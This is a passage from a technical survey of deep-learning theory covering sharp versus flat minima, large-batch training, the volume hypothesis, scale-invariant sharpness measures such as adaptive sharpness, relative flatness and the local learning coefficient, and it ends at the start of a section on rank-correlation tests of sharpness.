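Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving. Small batches had 256 examples, and large batches had 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They repeated each run from five random starts, and average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

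They measured sharpness as the worst loss in a small box around the solution:

$$\phi=100\times\frac{\max_{d}L(w+d)-L(w)}{1+L(w)},\qquad |d_i|\le\epsilon\,(|w_i|+1).$$

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so they ran ten steps of a standard optimiser. The table shows their results for $\epsilon=0.001$.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
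|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

A value of 925 means that the loss rose by more than 9 within the box. Giving ten classes equal probability produces a loss of only 2.3, so changing each weight by little more than 0.001 could make that network far worse than guessing. The direction of the change matters, because Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around large-batch solutions rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the dimensions in one example.

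They also plotted the loss along the straight line through a small-batch and a large-batch solution. The large-batch end looked much sharper in all six networks, and also along a curved path. Li and colleagues later showed that weight decay can make the small-batch end look sharper instead. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, used the Hessian and also reports greater sharpness after large-batch training, with a top eigenvalue 11.8 times higher and a generalisation difference of 1.61 points.

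Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient noise. With small batches, the noise can throw the weights out of a narrow basin but not out of a wide one. With large batches, it is too weak to do so, and training settles in the first basin it reaches. Three observations fit this account:

- Test accuracy fell sharply above a certain batch size, about 500 for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and 15,000 for the speech network.
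- Small-batch training ended 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as large-batch training.
- Large-batch training found flat, accurate solutions if it started from weights that had already had enough epochs of small-batch training. After only a few such epochs, it still ended at sharp solutions.

None of this isolates the noise, because small batches also mean more updates per epoch.

Sharpness and accuracy are also less closely related than the main result suggests. Large batches raised sharpness 167-fold on MNIST but reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points. In the shallow CIFAR-100 network, they raised sharpness only ninefold but reduced accuracy by 3.1 points.

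An experiment in the appendix is more damaging to the hypothesis, because it closed the accuracy gap without flat minima. When Keskar and colleagues randomly shifted, rotated and flipped the training images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. The sharpness of the large-batch solution was still 469. The deep CIFAR-100 network also did better with large batches, at a sharpness of 271.

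### More updates and larger learning rates

If noise makes the difference, one can restore it without going back to small batches. The noise in one SGD step has a variance proportional to $\eta^2/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, therefore increased the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which keeps this variance constant. They tested three changes on networks trained with SGD and momentum. For a 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on new images changed as follows:

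| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batch size 128 | 92.8% |
| Batch size 4,096, same learning rate and number of epochs | 86.1% |
| Learning rate raised by the square-root rule | 89.3% |
| Batch normalisation also computed over groups of 128 | 90.5% |
| Also trained for as many updates as with small batches | 93.1% |

With all three changes, large batches did better than small ones in five of six networks and 0.13 points worse in the other, so large batches are not inherently harmful. But matching the number of updates gave large batches 32 times as many passes through the data for this network, so the comparison favours them.

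Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, which seemed to rule out longer training as a remedy. Hoffer and colleagues found that continuing at a high learning rate improved final accuracy, although validation error stayed level until the learning rate dropped.

They explain this by comparing training to a random walk over a rugged surface, where the distance from the start grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Their networks followed this pattern at every batch size. If wide minima lie far from the start, reaching them takes very many updates. This explanation still assumes that flat minima matter. Hoffer and colleagues did not measure the sharpness of their improved solutions, so their results are evidence against the claim that large batches must generalise badly, but not against the flat-minimum hypothesis.

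Goyal and colleagues (2017) avoided the extra passes by increasing the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after a warmup. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports no loss of accuracy on ImageNet at batch sizes up to 8,192. Both Hoffer's rule and Goyal's preserve the total noise, which is the variance per step times the number of steps. With a batch $k$ times larger, Hoffer's rule keeps both factors the same, while Goyal's multiplies the variance by $k$ and divides the number of steps by $k$. However, Hoffer and colleagues found that the proportional rule worked less well on CIFAR-10.

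Full-batch training has no sampling noise, yet it can also generalise well. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites work by Geiping and colleagues (2022) in which full-batch gradient descent with explicit regularisation (added penalties that favour some solutions over others) performed about as well as SGD. Noise may still be how ordinary SGD reaches good solutions, but it isn't necessary for finding them.

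### What gradient noise selects

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, examine whether noise favours flat minima in the first place. They start from earlier results showing that, at small learning rates, SGD behaves roughly as if it minimised

$$L(w)+\frac\eta4\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\|\nabla L_{\mathcal B}(w)\|^2,$$

where $L_{\mathcal B}$ is the loss on a random batch. At a minimum of $L$, the gradients of the examples average to zero, and the second term measures how much batch gradients fluctuate around that average. Among equally good minima, SGD therefore prefers the one with the smallest fluctuations, which need not be the flattest.

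For a network with several outputs trained on half the squared error, let $\nabla f_j$ be the gradient of output $j$ and $s_j^2$ the variance of its label noise. If the noise is independent across outputs, the two quantities, averaged over the inputs, are

$$\text{trace}\approx\mathbb E\sum_j\|\nabla f_j\|^2,\qquad \text{fluctuation}\approx\mathbb E\sum_j s_j^2\,\|\nabla f_j\|^2.$$

If every output has equally noisy labels, the two are proportional, and SGD converges to the flattest solution. If the noise differs between outputs, SGD can reduce the fluctuations by making the network's low-noise outputs more sensitive and its high-noise outputs less sensitive.

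Xu and colleagues solve this exactly for linear networks of any depth. In a two-layer example, the network has to copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs, with label noise of standard deviation 1 on the first output and 10 on the second. Each input reaches its output through a first-layer weight $a$ and a second-layer weight $b$ with $ab=1$, as in the two-weight network. In the flattest solution, all four weights are 1 and the trace is 8. The solution with the smallest fluctuations has $a\approx0.38$ and $b\approx2.67$ for the first output, $a\approx1.19$ and $b\approx0.84$ for the second, and a trace of 18.7.

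The quiet output's first weight shrinks because its hidden unit also connects to the noisy output. That connection has a weight of zero but still receives gradients proportional to the unit's activity, so a less active unit produces less noise. In this example, the trace in very deep networks is about three times its minimum. When the noise is very uneven, this factor grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of the two standard deviations.

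In experiments, ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers also ended at sharper solutions when the label noise was more uneven. In the linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the rise in sharpness, which is good evidence that sampling noise caused it. Xu and colleagues suggest that uneven noise may make language models sharper, because common function words are easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

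The model is a limited account of large-batch training because it assumes a small learning rate, which excludes the edge of stability. The effect also disappears if the network fits every label exactly, because every example's gradient is then zero. Still, the model is a counterexample to the general claim that gradient noise drives training towards flat minima. All the minima in the model compute the same function, so the sharpness that SGD selects has no effect on test error.

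### Do good solutions occupy more space?

The volume hypothesis explains generalisation without relying on the optimiser. The hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data fill far more of the space, so almost any method of fitting the data will find one. Fan and colleagues connect this to flatness by noting that flat minima have larger volumes. The difference can be enormous in high dimensions. A basin 1% wider in each of 10,000 directions has about $10^{43}$ times the volume.

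Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this with an optimiser called guess and check, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 until a network classifies all the training examples correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, on two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 with 2 to 32 training examples. LeNet could fit the training examples and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so the architecture alone did not guarantee generalisation. Yet the randomly guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by SGD, and much better than linear classifiers.

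To compare SGD with guessing, Chiang and colleagues normalised each layer before computing the loss, because scaling up the weights of a correct classifier can make its loss as low as one likes. They then compared only networks with similar losses. Otherwise SGD would do much better, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. Volume might therefore explain why low-loss solutions generalise, but not why training finds them.

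Guess and check is also practical only for tiny datasets. If a network's answers were random, fitting 32 examples in two classes would take about four billion guesses, and fitting 30 examples in ten classes would take $10^{30}$. For somewhat larger datasets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that improve the weights step by step without gradients. They found that the resulting networks also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but acknowledge that this isn't direct evidence about volume.

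Peleg and Hein (2024) disputed the result in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein found that guessed networks generalise worse than networks trained with SGD, and traced the earlier finding to the choice of initialisation and loss normalisation. Wider networks improved the results of SGD but not those of guess and check. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that guess and check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases in matrix factorisation, a simple model of a neural network.

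Simulations based on molecular dynamics had supported the volume hypothesis on larger datasets, so Pakman and colleagues suspected that the answer depends on the amount of data. They studied convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and counted how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, works as follows:

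1. Start with an equal estimate $g$ of the number of networks for every combination of accuracies.
2. Flip a few weights at random, and accept the change with probability $\min(1,\,g_{\text{old}}/g_{\text{new}})$, so that the walk favours rare combinations.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor greater than 1.
4. When all combinations have had a similar number of visits, reduce the factor and continue until it is almost 1.

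Among networks with perfect training accuracy, $g$ peaks at the test accuracy that random guessing would almost certainly reach. The table compares this accuracy with that of full-batch gradient training for the smallest network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
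| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Random solutions do much better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, so volume accounts for part of generalisation. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks with more data, which would reconcile the conflicting studies. Their evidence is mixed and comes from training sets of no more than 600 examples. On MNIST, the accuracy gap fell from 30 to 13.5 points as data increased, but random solutions went from making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient training to 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the error ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

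Pakman and colleagues also trained every network with small batches. Full-batch training gave higher average accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs. These networks' advantage over random guessing therefore doesn't come from small-batch noise.

### Where the bias comes from

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) argue that the loss function does not explain Chiang's result. They reproduced it with squared error instead of cross-entropy, but could not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions. They say that random weights in ordinary networks nearly always produce simple functions, which generalise if they fit the data. In a ReLU network, this might happen because a hidden unit that outputs zero on every input contributes nothing, so a wide range of its weights gives the same, simpler function.

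Pakman and colleagues agree that volume is a consequence of this simplicity bias. They object that "good solutions occupy more space" is not a basic explanation, because the training data alone don't determine which solutions are good. But a preference for simple functions is a property of the network that researchers can measure before choosing a task.

If a random guess produces the target function with probability $p$, guess and check needs about $1/p$ tries and generalises as if it had chosen from only about $1/p$ functions. That corresponds to a description length of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. For $p=2^{-100}$, choosing a function that fits 1,000 examples from a list of $2^{100}$ fixed in advance would guarantee a test error below about 7% with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of weights.

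Some evidence also comes from directly weakening the bias towards simple functions. Pakman and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues did this by moving networks into a "chaotic" regime, where random weights produce more complex functions. The networks generalised worse.

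## Rescaled networks and the search for a measure that ignores scale

The measures of flatness used in the large-batch debate depend on a network's weights as well as on the function it computes. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a good solution as sharp as one likes without changing any of the network's outputs. Researchers have since proposed several measures that ignore the scale of the weights.

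### The rescaling theorems

Dinh and colleagues used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks to argue against each common definition of flatness. In a network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first-layer weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the second-layer weights by $\alpha$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Their theorems cover every minimum except trivial ones, such as those where all the weights of a layer are zero.

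Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant error. By this definition, every non-trivial minimum is infinitely flat. In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the loss stays below 0.00005 wherever $ab$ is between 0.99 and 1.01. This strip has an area of 0.046 between $a=1$ and $a=10$, and the same area between $a=10$ and $a=100$. Each further tenfold increase in $a$ adds the same amount, so the total area is infinite. The theorem doesn't rule out comparing volumes inside a fixed box, as the guess-and-check experiments did, but the result then depends on the choice of box.

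Rescaling can also make the top eigenvalue arbitrarily large, and the trace rises with it. Rescaling divides the curvature along the first-layer weights by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the curvature along the second-layer weights by $\alpha^2$. In the two-weight network, moving from $(1,1)$ to $(10,\,0.1)$ raises the top eigenvalue from 2 to 100.01, and moving to $(1000,\,0.001)$ raises it to about a million.

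In deeper networks, ignoring a few extreme eigenvalues does not avoid the problem, because rescaling can enlarge many at once. If the Hessian has $r$ nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has $m$ weights, rescaling can push at least $r-m$ eigenvalues above any chosen value. With 900 nonzero eigenvalues and 100 weights in the smallest layer, that is at least 800.

Keskar and colleagues measured the worst loss within a small distance of the solution. Rescaling can defeat this measure by shrinking a layer until its weights lie within that distance of zero, because the neighbourhood then includes a network that gives the same output for every input. For example, the loss rises by at most 0.011 within a distance of 0.1 of $(1,1)$, but it reaches 0.5 at $(10,\,0)$, which is within the same distance of the rescaled solution $(10,\,0.1)$.

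Dinh and colleagues also considered changes of variable that aren't symmetries. Suppose a loss with one weight has two minima, at $w=1$ and $w=8$, each with curvature 1. Storing the weight as $u$, where $w=u^3$, moves the minima to $u=1$ and $u=2$. The curvature at each minimum is multiplied by the square of $dw/du=3u^2$, so it becomes 9 at the first and 144 at the second. The functions at the two minima and their test errors don't change.

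### What the theorems refute

The theorems show that raw sharpness alone can't explain generalisation. If a network at $(1,1)$ does well on new data, the network at $(10,\,0.1)$ does equally well despite its high curvature.

Rescaling can make a good solution look arbitrarily sharp, but there is a limit to how flat it can make a bad one look. On the valley $ab=1$, for example, the top eigenvalue $a^2+b^2$ has no upper limit but can't fall below 2. Normalisation removes the lower limit. Weight normalisation replaces a unit's incoming weights with $s\,v/\|v\|$ and trains the scale $s$ and the vector $v$ instead. Multiplying $v$ by 10 leaves the output unchanged and divides the curvature with respect to $v$ by 100, so every minimum has equivalents that are arbitrarily flat or sharp in $v$.

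The argument does not settle whether raw sharpness can rank the minima that training actually finds. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among these minima, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. Where training ends up on the valley depends on the starting weights and the learning rate. With very small steps, $a^2-b^2$ stays constant, so a run that starts with weights of similar size won't end at $(10,\,0.1)$, where the difference is 99.99. Gradient descent also can't stay at that point if the learning rate is above 0.02. Raw sharpness might therefore be a useful guide when all the networks have similar starting weights and training settings, but a change in either could alter the ranking.

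One version of Keskar's measure searches only a random subspace. Dinh and colleagues found no comparable way to manipulate this version in ordinary ReLU networks, but with weight normalisation they could make it arbitrarily low too.

### Perturbations in proportion to the weights

The simplest repair is to change each weight by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. Kwon and colleagues did this in *ASAM* (2021), which introduced adaptive sharpness. With $|w|$ as the list of the weights' sizes and all operations applied weight by weight, the usual version is

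$$\max_{\|d/|w|\|\le\rho} L(w+d)-L(w).$$

If one multiplies a weight by 10, the allowed change to it also becomes 10 times larger, so the set of networks within reach stays the same. This works for individual hidden units as well as whole layers, whereas filter normalisation reliably cancels only the rescaling of layers. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that at a minimum, for a small radius $\rho$, adaptive sharpness is $\rho^2/2$ times the top eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian, whose entries are $|w_i||w_j|H_{ij}$. In the two-weight network this matrix is

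$$\begin{pmatrix}a^2b^2&ab\\ab&a^2b^2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

everywhere on the positive branch of the valley. Its top eigenvalue is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 2 at $(10,\,0.1)$.

*ASAM* also uses adaptive sharpness in an upper bound on test loss. The bound is not invariant to rescaling, even though adaptive sharpness is, because another term depends on the squared length of the weight vector, which is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$.

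Adaptive sharpness is also not invariant to symmetries that mix weights. The linear network with two hidden units computes $(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)x$, so the settings $a=(1,0)$, $b=(1,0)$ and $a=(1,1)$, $b=(11,-10)$ both give $f(x)=x$. With the same single training example, the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian at these settings is $2(a_1b_1)^2+2(a_2b_2)^2$, which is 2 for the first and 442 for the second.

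### Relative flatness

Relative flatness starts from the data instead of the rescaling symmetry. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) splits the generalisation gap into two parts, representativeness and feature robustness. Representativeness describes how well the training examples approximate the distribution they came from. Feature robustness describes how much the loss changes when the features (the numbers entering a chosen layer) change slightly.

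The link with flatness is that a layer can't distinguish a change in its features from a matching change in its weights. If the layer has weight matrix $W$ and features $h$, then for any matrix $A$,

$$W(h+Ah)=(W+WA)h.$$

Robustness to small relative changes in the features is therefore the same as robustness to weight changes that are proportional to the weights. Write $w_s$ for the weights entering unit $s$ and $H_{s,s'}$ for the block of the Hessian that belongs to units $s$ and $s'$. The measure is

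$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}(w_s^\top w_{s'})\,\operatorname{tr}H_{s,s'}.$$

For the second layer of the two-weight network, $\kappa=b^2\cdot a^2=1$ along the whole valley. In ordinary linear regression, the Hessian doesn't depend on the weights, so $\kappa$ is a constant times the squared length of the weight vector. Penalising $\kappa$ therefore gives ridge regression.

Under this derivation, flatness should matter if two conditions given in *FAM* (2023) hold: the training data must be representative, and the correct label must stay the same when the features change slightly. If two images of different classes have nearly identical features, a network with low $\kappa$ will tend to give both the same label and so misclassify one. The measure can't detect this problem in examples outside the training set.

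For some convolutional networks, one can compute this curvature exactly, without random probes. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, study networks whose last convolutional layer feeds into an average over all image positions, followed by softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. For a single example, the trace of the Hessian for that layer's weights is $\|\bar\phi\|^2(1-\sum_c p_c^2)$, where $\bar\phi$ is the average patch of input that the layer receives and $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$.

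Other work replaces $\kappa$ for the final layer with a simpler upper bound,

$$\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\Big(1-\sum_c p_c^2\Big).$$

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) points out that this substitution loses an invariance that $\kappa$ has. Softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no prediction. With one feature and two classes, the weights $(1,-1)$ and $(11,\,9)$ give identical probabilities, but $\|W\|^2$ is 2 for the first pair and 202 for the second. Subtracting the average of the class weights fixes this, because both pairs become $(1,-1)$. Smaller shifts also change the bound. The common convention of setting one class's weights to zero turns $(1,-1)$ into $(2,\,0)$ and doubles the bound. Opazo proves that, for any number of classes, the bound doubles on average over the choice of class.

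### Treating equivalent networks as one point

A more general approach is to merge each set of equivalent weight settings into a single point and measure curvature on the resulting space, called a quotient. In the two-weight network, each point in the quotient is identified by the product $ab$, so the valley becomes the point $ab=1$. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses quotients to separate flatness that comes from how the weights represent a function from flatness that is a property of the function itself.

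*Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) applies the idea to transformers. Attention uses two weight matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to decide how strongly one position in a text should draw on another, but only their product $W_QW_K^\top$ affects the result. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QA^{-1}$ and $W_K$ with $W_KA^\top$ leaves the product unchanged. The same kind of mixing raised adaptive sharpness from 2 to 442 in the linear network. A second pair of matrices in the layer has the same symmetry. If all four matrices are $d\times d$, the layer has $4d^2$ weights, and the two symmetries make $2d^2$ of them redundant. Andriushchenko and colleagues had checked that adaptive sharpness does not change when one multiplies $W_Q$ by a number and divides $W_K$ by it, but this is only one of the $d^2$ degrees of freedom in $A$.

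Da Silva and colleagues measure what they call geodesic sharpness:

1. Choose a metric, a rule for the length of a small weight change, that gives equivalent changes at equivalent weight settings the same length.
2. Remove the part of each change that only moves between equivalent settings.
3. From the trained weights, follow the straightest possible curve under this metric, called a geodesic, in each remaining direction.
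4. Record the largest rise in the loss among curves of length $\rho$ or less.

For large networks, the new measure uses approximations of the curves. With a suitable metric, keeping only the straight-line part of each curve gives adaptive sharpness. The new measure differs from adaptive sharpness because it also includes how the curves bend and can remove a wider class of symmetries.

The symmetry narrows the choice of metric but doesn't determine it, and Da Silva and colleagues use two. For the two-weight network with $\rho=0.1$, one gives a rise of 0.0115 and the other 0.0100, compared with 0.0107 for adaptive sharpness. Each measure gives the same value at $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$.

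The choice of metric matters more in larger models. Da Silva and colleagues solved the case of a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. One metric gives a sharpness proportional to the square of the largest coefficient if training has reached the least-squares solution. The other metric gives a sharpness that measures, to leading order, the distance between the learned coefficients and the least-squares solution. Two measures that respect the same symmetry can therefore rank the same networks differently.

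Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, tries to connect the quotient to test error by proof. Miyagawa defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian on the quotient. For networks with one output that fit their training data exactly under squared error, this equals the average squared length of the output's gradient on the quotient. The argument then has three steps:

- If SGD with batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$ is stable at a solution, the trace is at most $2B/\eta$.
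- A small trace limits how fast the output changes with the input. The reasoning resembles the step from weights to features in relative flatness, because the first layer receives the input only through a product with its weights.
- If new inputs lie close to training inputs, an output that changes slowly will have a similar error on both.

Miyagawa tested the first step on a network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples. Of 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size, 11 were stable, and all 11 satisfied the bound. The experiment did not test whether the bound predicts test error.

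The first step also applies to an idealised SGD that moves on the quotient, but ordinary SGD moves in the raw weights, where equivalent points differ. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, gradient descent on the two-weight network is stable at $(1,1)$ but not at $(10,\,0.1)$, although both are the same point of the quotient. The last step requires training inputs that cover the input space closely, which is hard to achieve for images or text. Dinh and colleagues had also warned that sensitivity to the input depends on how the input is represented, just as sharpness depends on how the function is represented.

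### Confident classifiers look flat

None of these repairs accounts for the scale of the outputs. If a classifier gets every training example right, enlarging its scores can still flatten the cross-entropy loss without changing any decision. For one example with two classes and a single weight $w$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-w})$ and its curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right class. The adaptive version multiplies this curvature by $w^2$.

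| $w$ | Probability of the right class | Curvature | Adaptive curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The curvature falls exponentially as $w$ grows, so multiplying by $w^2$ can't compensate. Relative flatness appears to have the same weakness, because the factor $1-\sum_c p_c^2$ in Taleghani and colleagues' formula approaches zero when one probability approaches 1.

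Unlike rescaling layers, this change alters the function. It leaves the test error the same but can raise the test loss. For example, if the right class scores 2 below the wrong one on a test example, the loss is 2.13. Doubling all the scores raises it to 4.02, so the network with the flatter training loss has the higher loss on that example.

Andriushchenko and colleagues adopt a remedy that they credit to Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, who derived a scale-free definition of flatness from PAC-Bayes bounds. Before computing the loss, one divides each example's class scores, or logits, by their standard deviation:

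$$\tilde f_c=\frac{f_c}{\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K(f_k-\bar f)^2}},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar f$ is the average score. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2.45, 1.22 and 0, and so do scores of 8, 4 and 0.

Logit normalisation fixes the scaling problem, but the landscape it measures is different from the one the network trained on. With ten classes, no normalised network can give any class a probability above about 76%, so the loss can't fall below 0.28, and weights that nearly minimise the original loss needn't be near a minimum of the new one. Because each example's logits are divided separately, normalisation removes the network's overall scale and also the differences in confidence between easy and hard examples, which may carry information about generalisation.

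### The local learning coefficient

A different approach asks how the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as one lowers the tolerance. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt it to individual trained networks. Take a small ball around a minimum $w^*$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights in it whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

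$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The definition uses the average loss over the true data distribution, for which the training loss stands in when one estimates $\lambda$ in practice.

For the loss $w^2$, the weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form an interval of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. For $w^4$ the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac14$. Reducing the tolerance $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. The Hessian of $w^4$ at zero is zero, so it doesn't show that the point is a minimum. Halving the tolerance adds $\lambda$ bits to the description length of the weights.

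Ordinary curvature changes the constant $c$ but not the exponent $\lambda$, so the losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$ both have $\lambda=\tfrac12$. If the loss around a minimum with $d$ weights curves upwards in every direction, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. The coefficient therefore measures how many directions affect the loss, and how strongly as the tolerance goes to zero, rather than whether a valley is gentle or steep.

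A smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. It multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive limits, which can alter $c$, and therefore the volume at any fixed tolerance, but not $\lambda$. In the two-weight network, $\lambda$ is ½ everywhere on the valley, since the loss is quadratic across the valley and constant along it.

To estimate $\lambda$ in a large network, Lau and colleagues use random sampling:

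1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Take small SGD steps, adding random noise and a weak pull back towards $w^*$. With $n$ training examples, they set the noise so that the walk visits weights $w$ with probability roughly proportional to $e^{-(n/\ln n)L(w)}$ near $w^*$.
3. Average the loss over the walk and compute
$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\overline{L(w)}-L(w^*)\Big).$$

If the pull is weak enough to ignore, the average loss is $\tfrac12\ln n/n$ on $w^2$ and $\tfrac14\ln n/n$ on $w^4$, so the formula gives ½ and ¼. This average loss resembles the average rise in loss in a PAC-Bayes bound, except that the noise adapts to the landscape instead of being the same in every direction.

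The estimates were accurate in linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true values are known. Lau and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower coefficient and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. These settings could affect both quantities separately, so the experiment doesn't show that a lower coefficient causes better generalisation. The true values for this network are also unknown, so the estimates can only be used to compare similar runs.

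The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the coefficient among current interpretability tools and notes that it can separate models with similar training losses. Estimating it by sampling can take many passes through the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the volume at a finite tolerance, which takes far fewer samples and works away from minima. However, this volume lacks the invariance, which holds only for the exponent.

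The theory is strongest for Bayesian learning, which averages over all weight settings according to how well they explain the data. It favours regions where $nL(w^*)+\lambda\ln n$ is lower. With 50,000 examples, reducing the coefficient $\lambda$ by 100 offsets an increase in training loss of about 0.02. Lau and colleagues expect the coefficient to be useful for networks trained by SGD too, but write that it is unknown whether its connection with generalisation carries over.

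### Is invariance necessary, and is it enough?

A flatness measure can explain why a particular function generalises only if it doesn't change when the network is rescaled. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ give the same function, so a quantity that differs between them can't be what makes that function work on new data.

A guarantee can be valid even if it depends on scale. In the PAC-Bayes bound of the previous section, the terms that depend on noise grow with the cube root of the product of the trace and the squared weight norm. That product is 4 at $(1,1)$ and about 10,000 at $(10,\,0.1)$, so those terms are about 14 times larger at the second point. The bound still holds at both points, and since both compute the same function, one can use the smaller value.

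For questions about training, invariance would discard the relevant information, because the largest stable learning rate differs between the two points.

Invariance isn't enough either. Any raw measure can easily be made invariant by reporting its lowest value over all equivalent weight settings. Opazo does this for the bound on relative flatness by subtracting the average class weights. Opazo also shows that a measure can fail for reasons unrelated to symmetry. In a training set of three examples, a published robustness guarantee based on the bound allowed the loss on one example to rise by 0.000011 after a small change to the input, but the loss rose by 0.0023, over 210 times as much. The guarantee ignored the slopes of the loss on individual examples, which cancel in the average over the training set but aren't zero for each example. Making the bound invariant would have lowered the allowed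 rise further.

Lau and colleagues give a similar warning about their own measure. Let $f_1$ be a simple function and $f_2$ a random lookup table, and build a model with one weight between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x).$$

If $f_1$ is the correct function, the coefficient at $w=1$ is ½. If $f_2$ is correct, the coefficient at $w=0$ is only 1/16, because the factor $w^8$ makes the output almost insensitive to $w$ near zero. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution, although it has no pattern that could extend to new inputs. A low coefficient means a function is easy for the model to represent. Whether such functions work on new data depends on how well the architecture suits the task.

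## Correlation tests of sharpness across many trained models

A sharpness measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the weights can still fail to predict test error, so researchers have to check it on real networks. Keskar and colleagues compared only two batch sizes. Later studies measured sharpness and test error in dozens to thousands of trained networks and calculated how closely the ranking by sharpness matched the ranking by test error.

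### Kendall's coefficient

The usual statistic is Kendall's rank correlation coefficient. For $M$ models with sharpness $s_i$ and test error $t_i$, it is

$$\tau=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(s_i-s_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(t_i-t_j).$$

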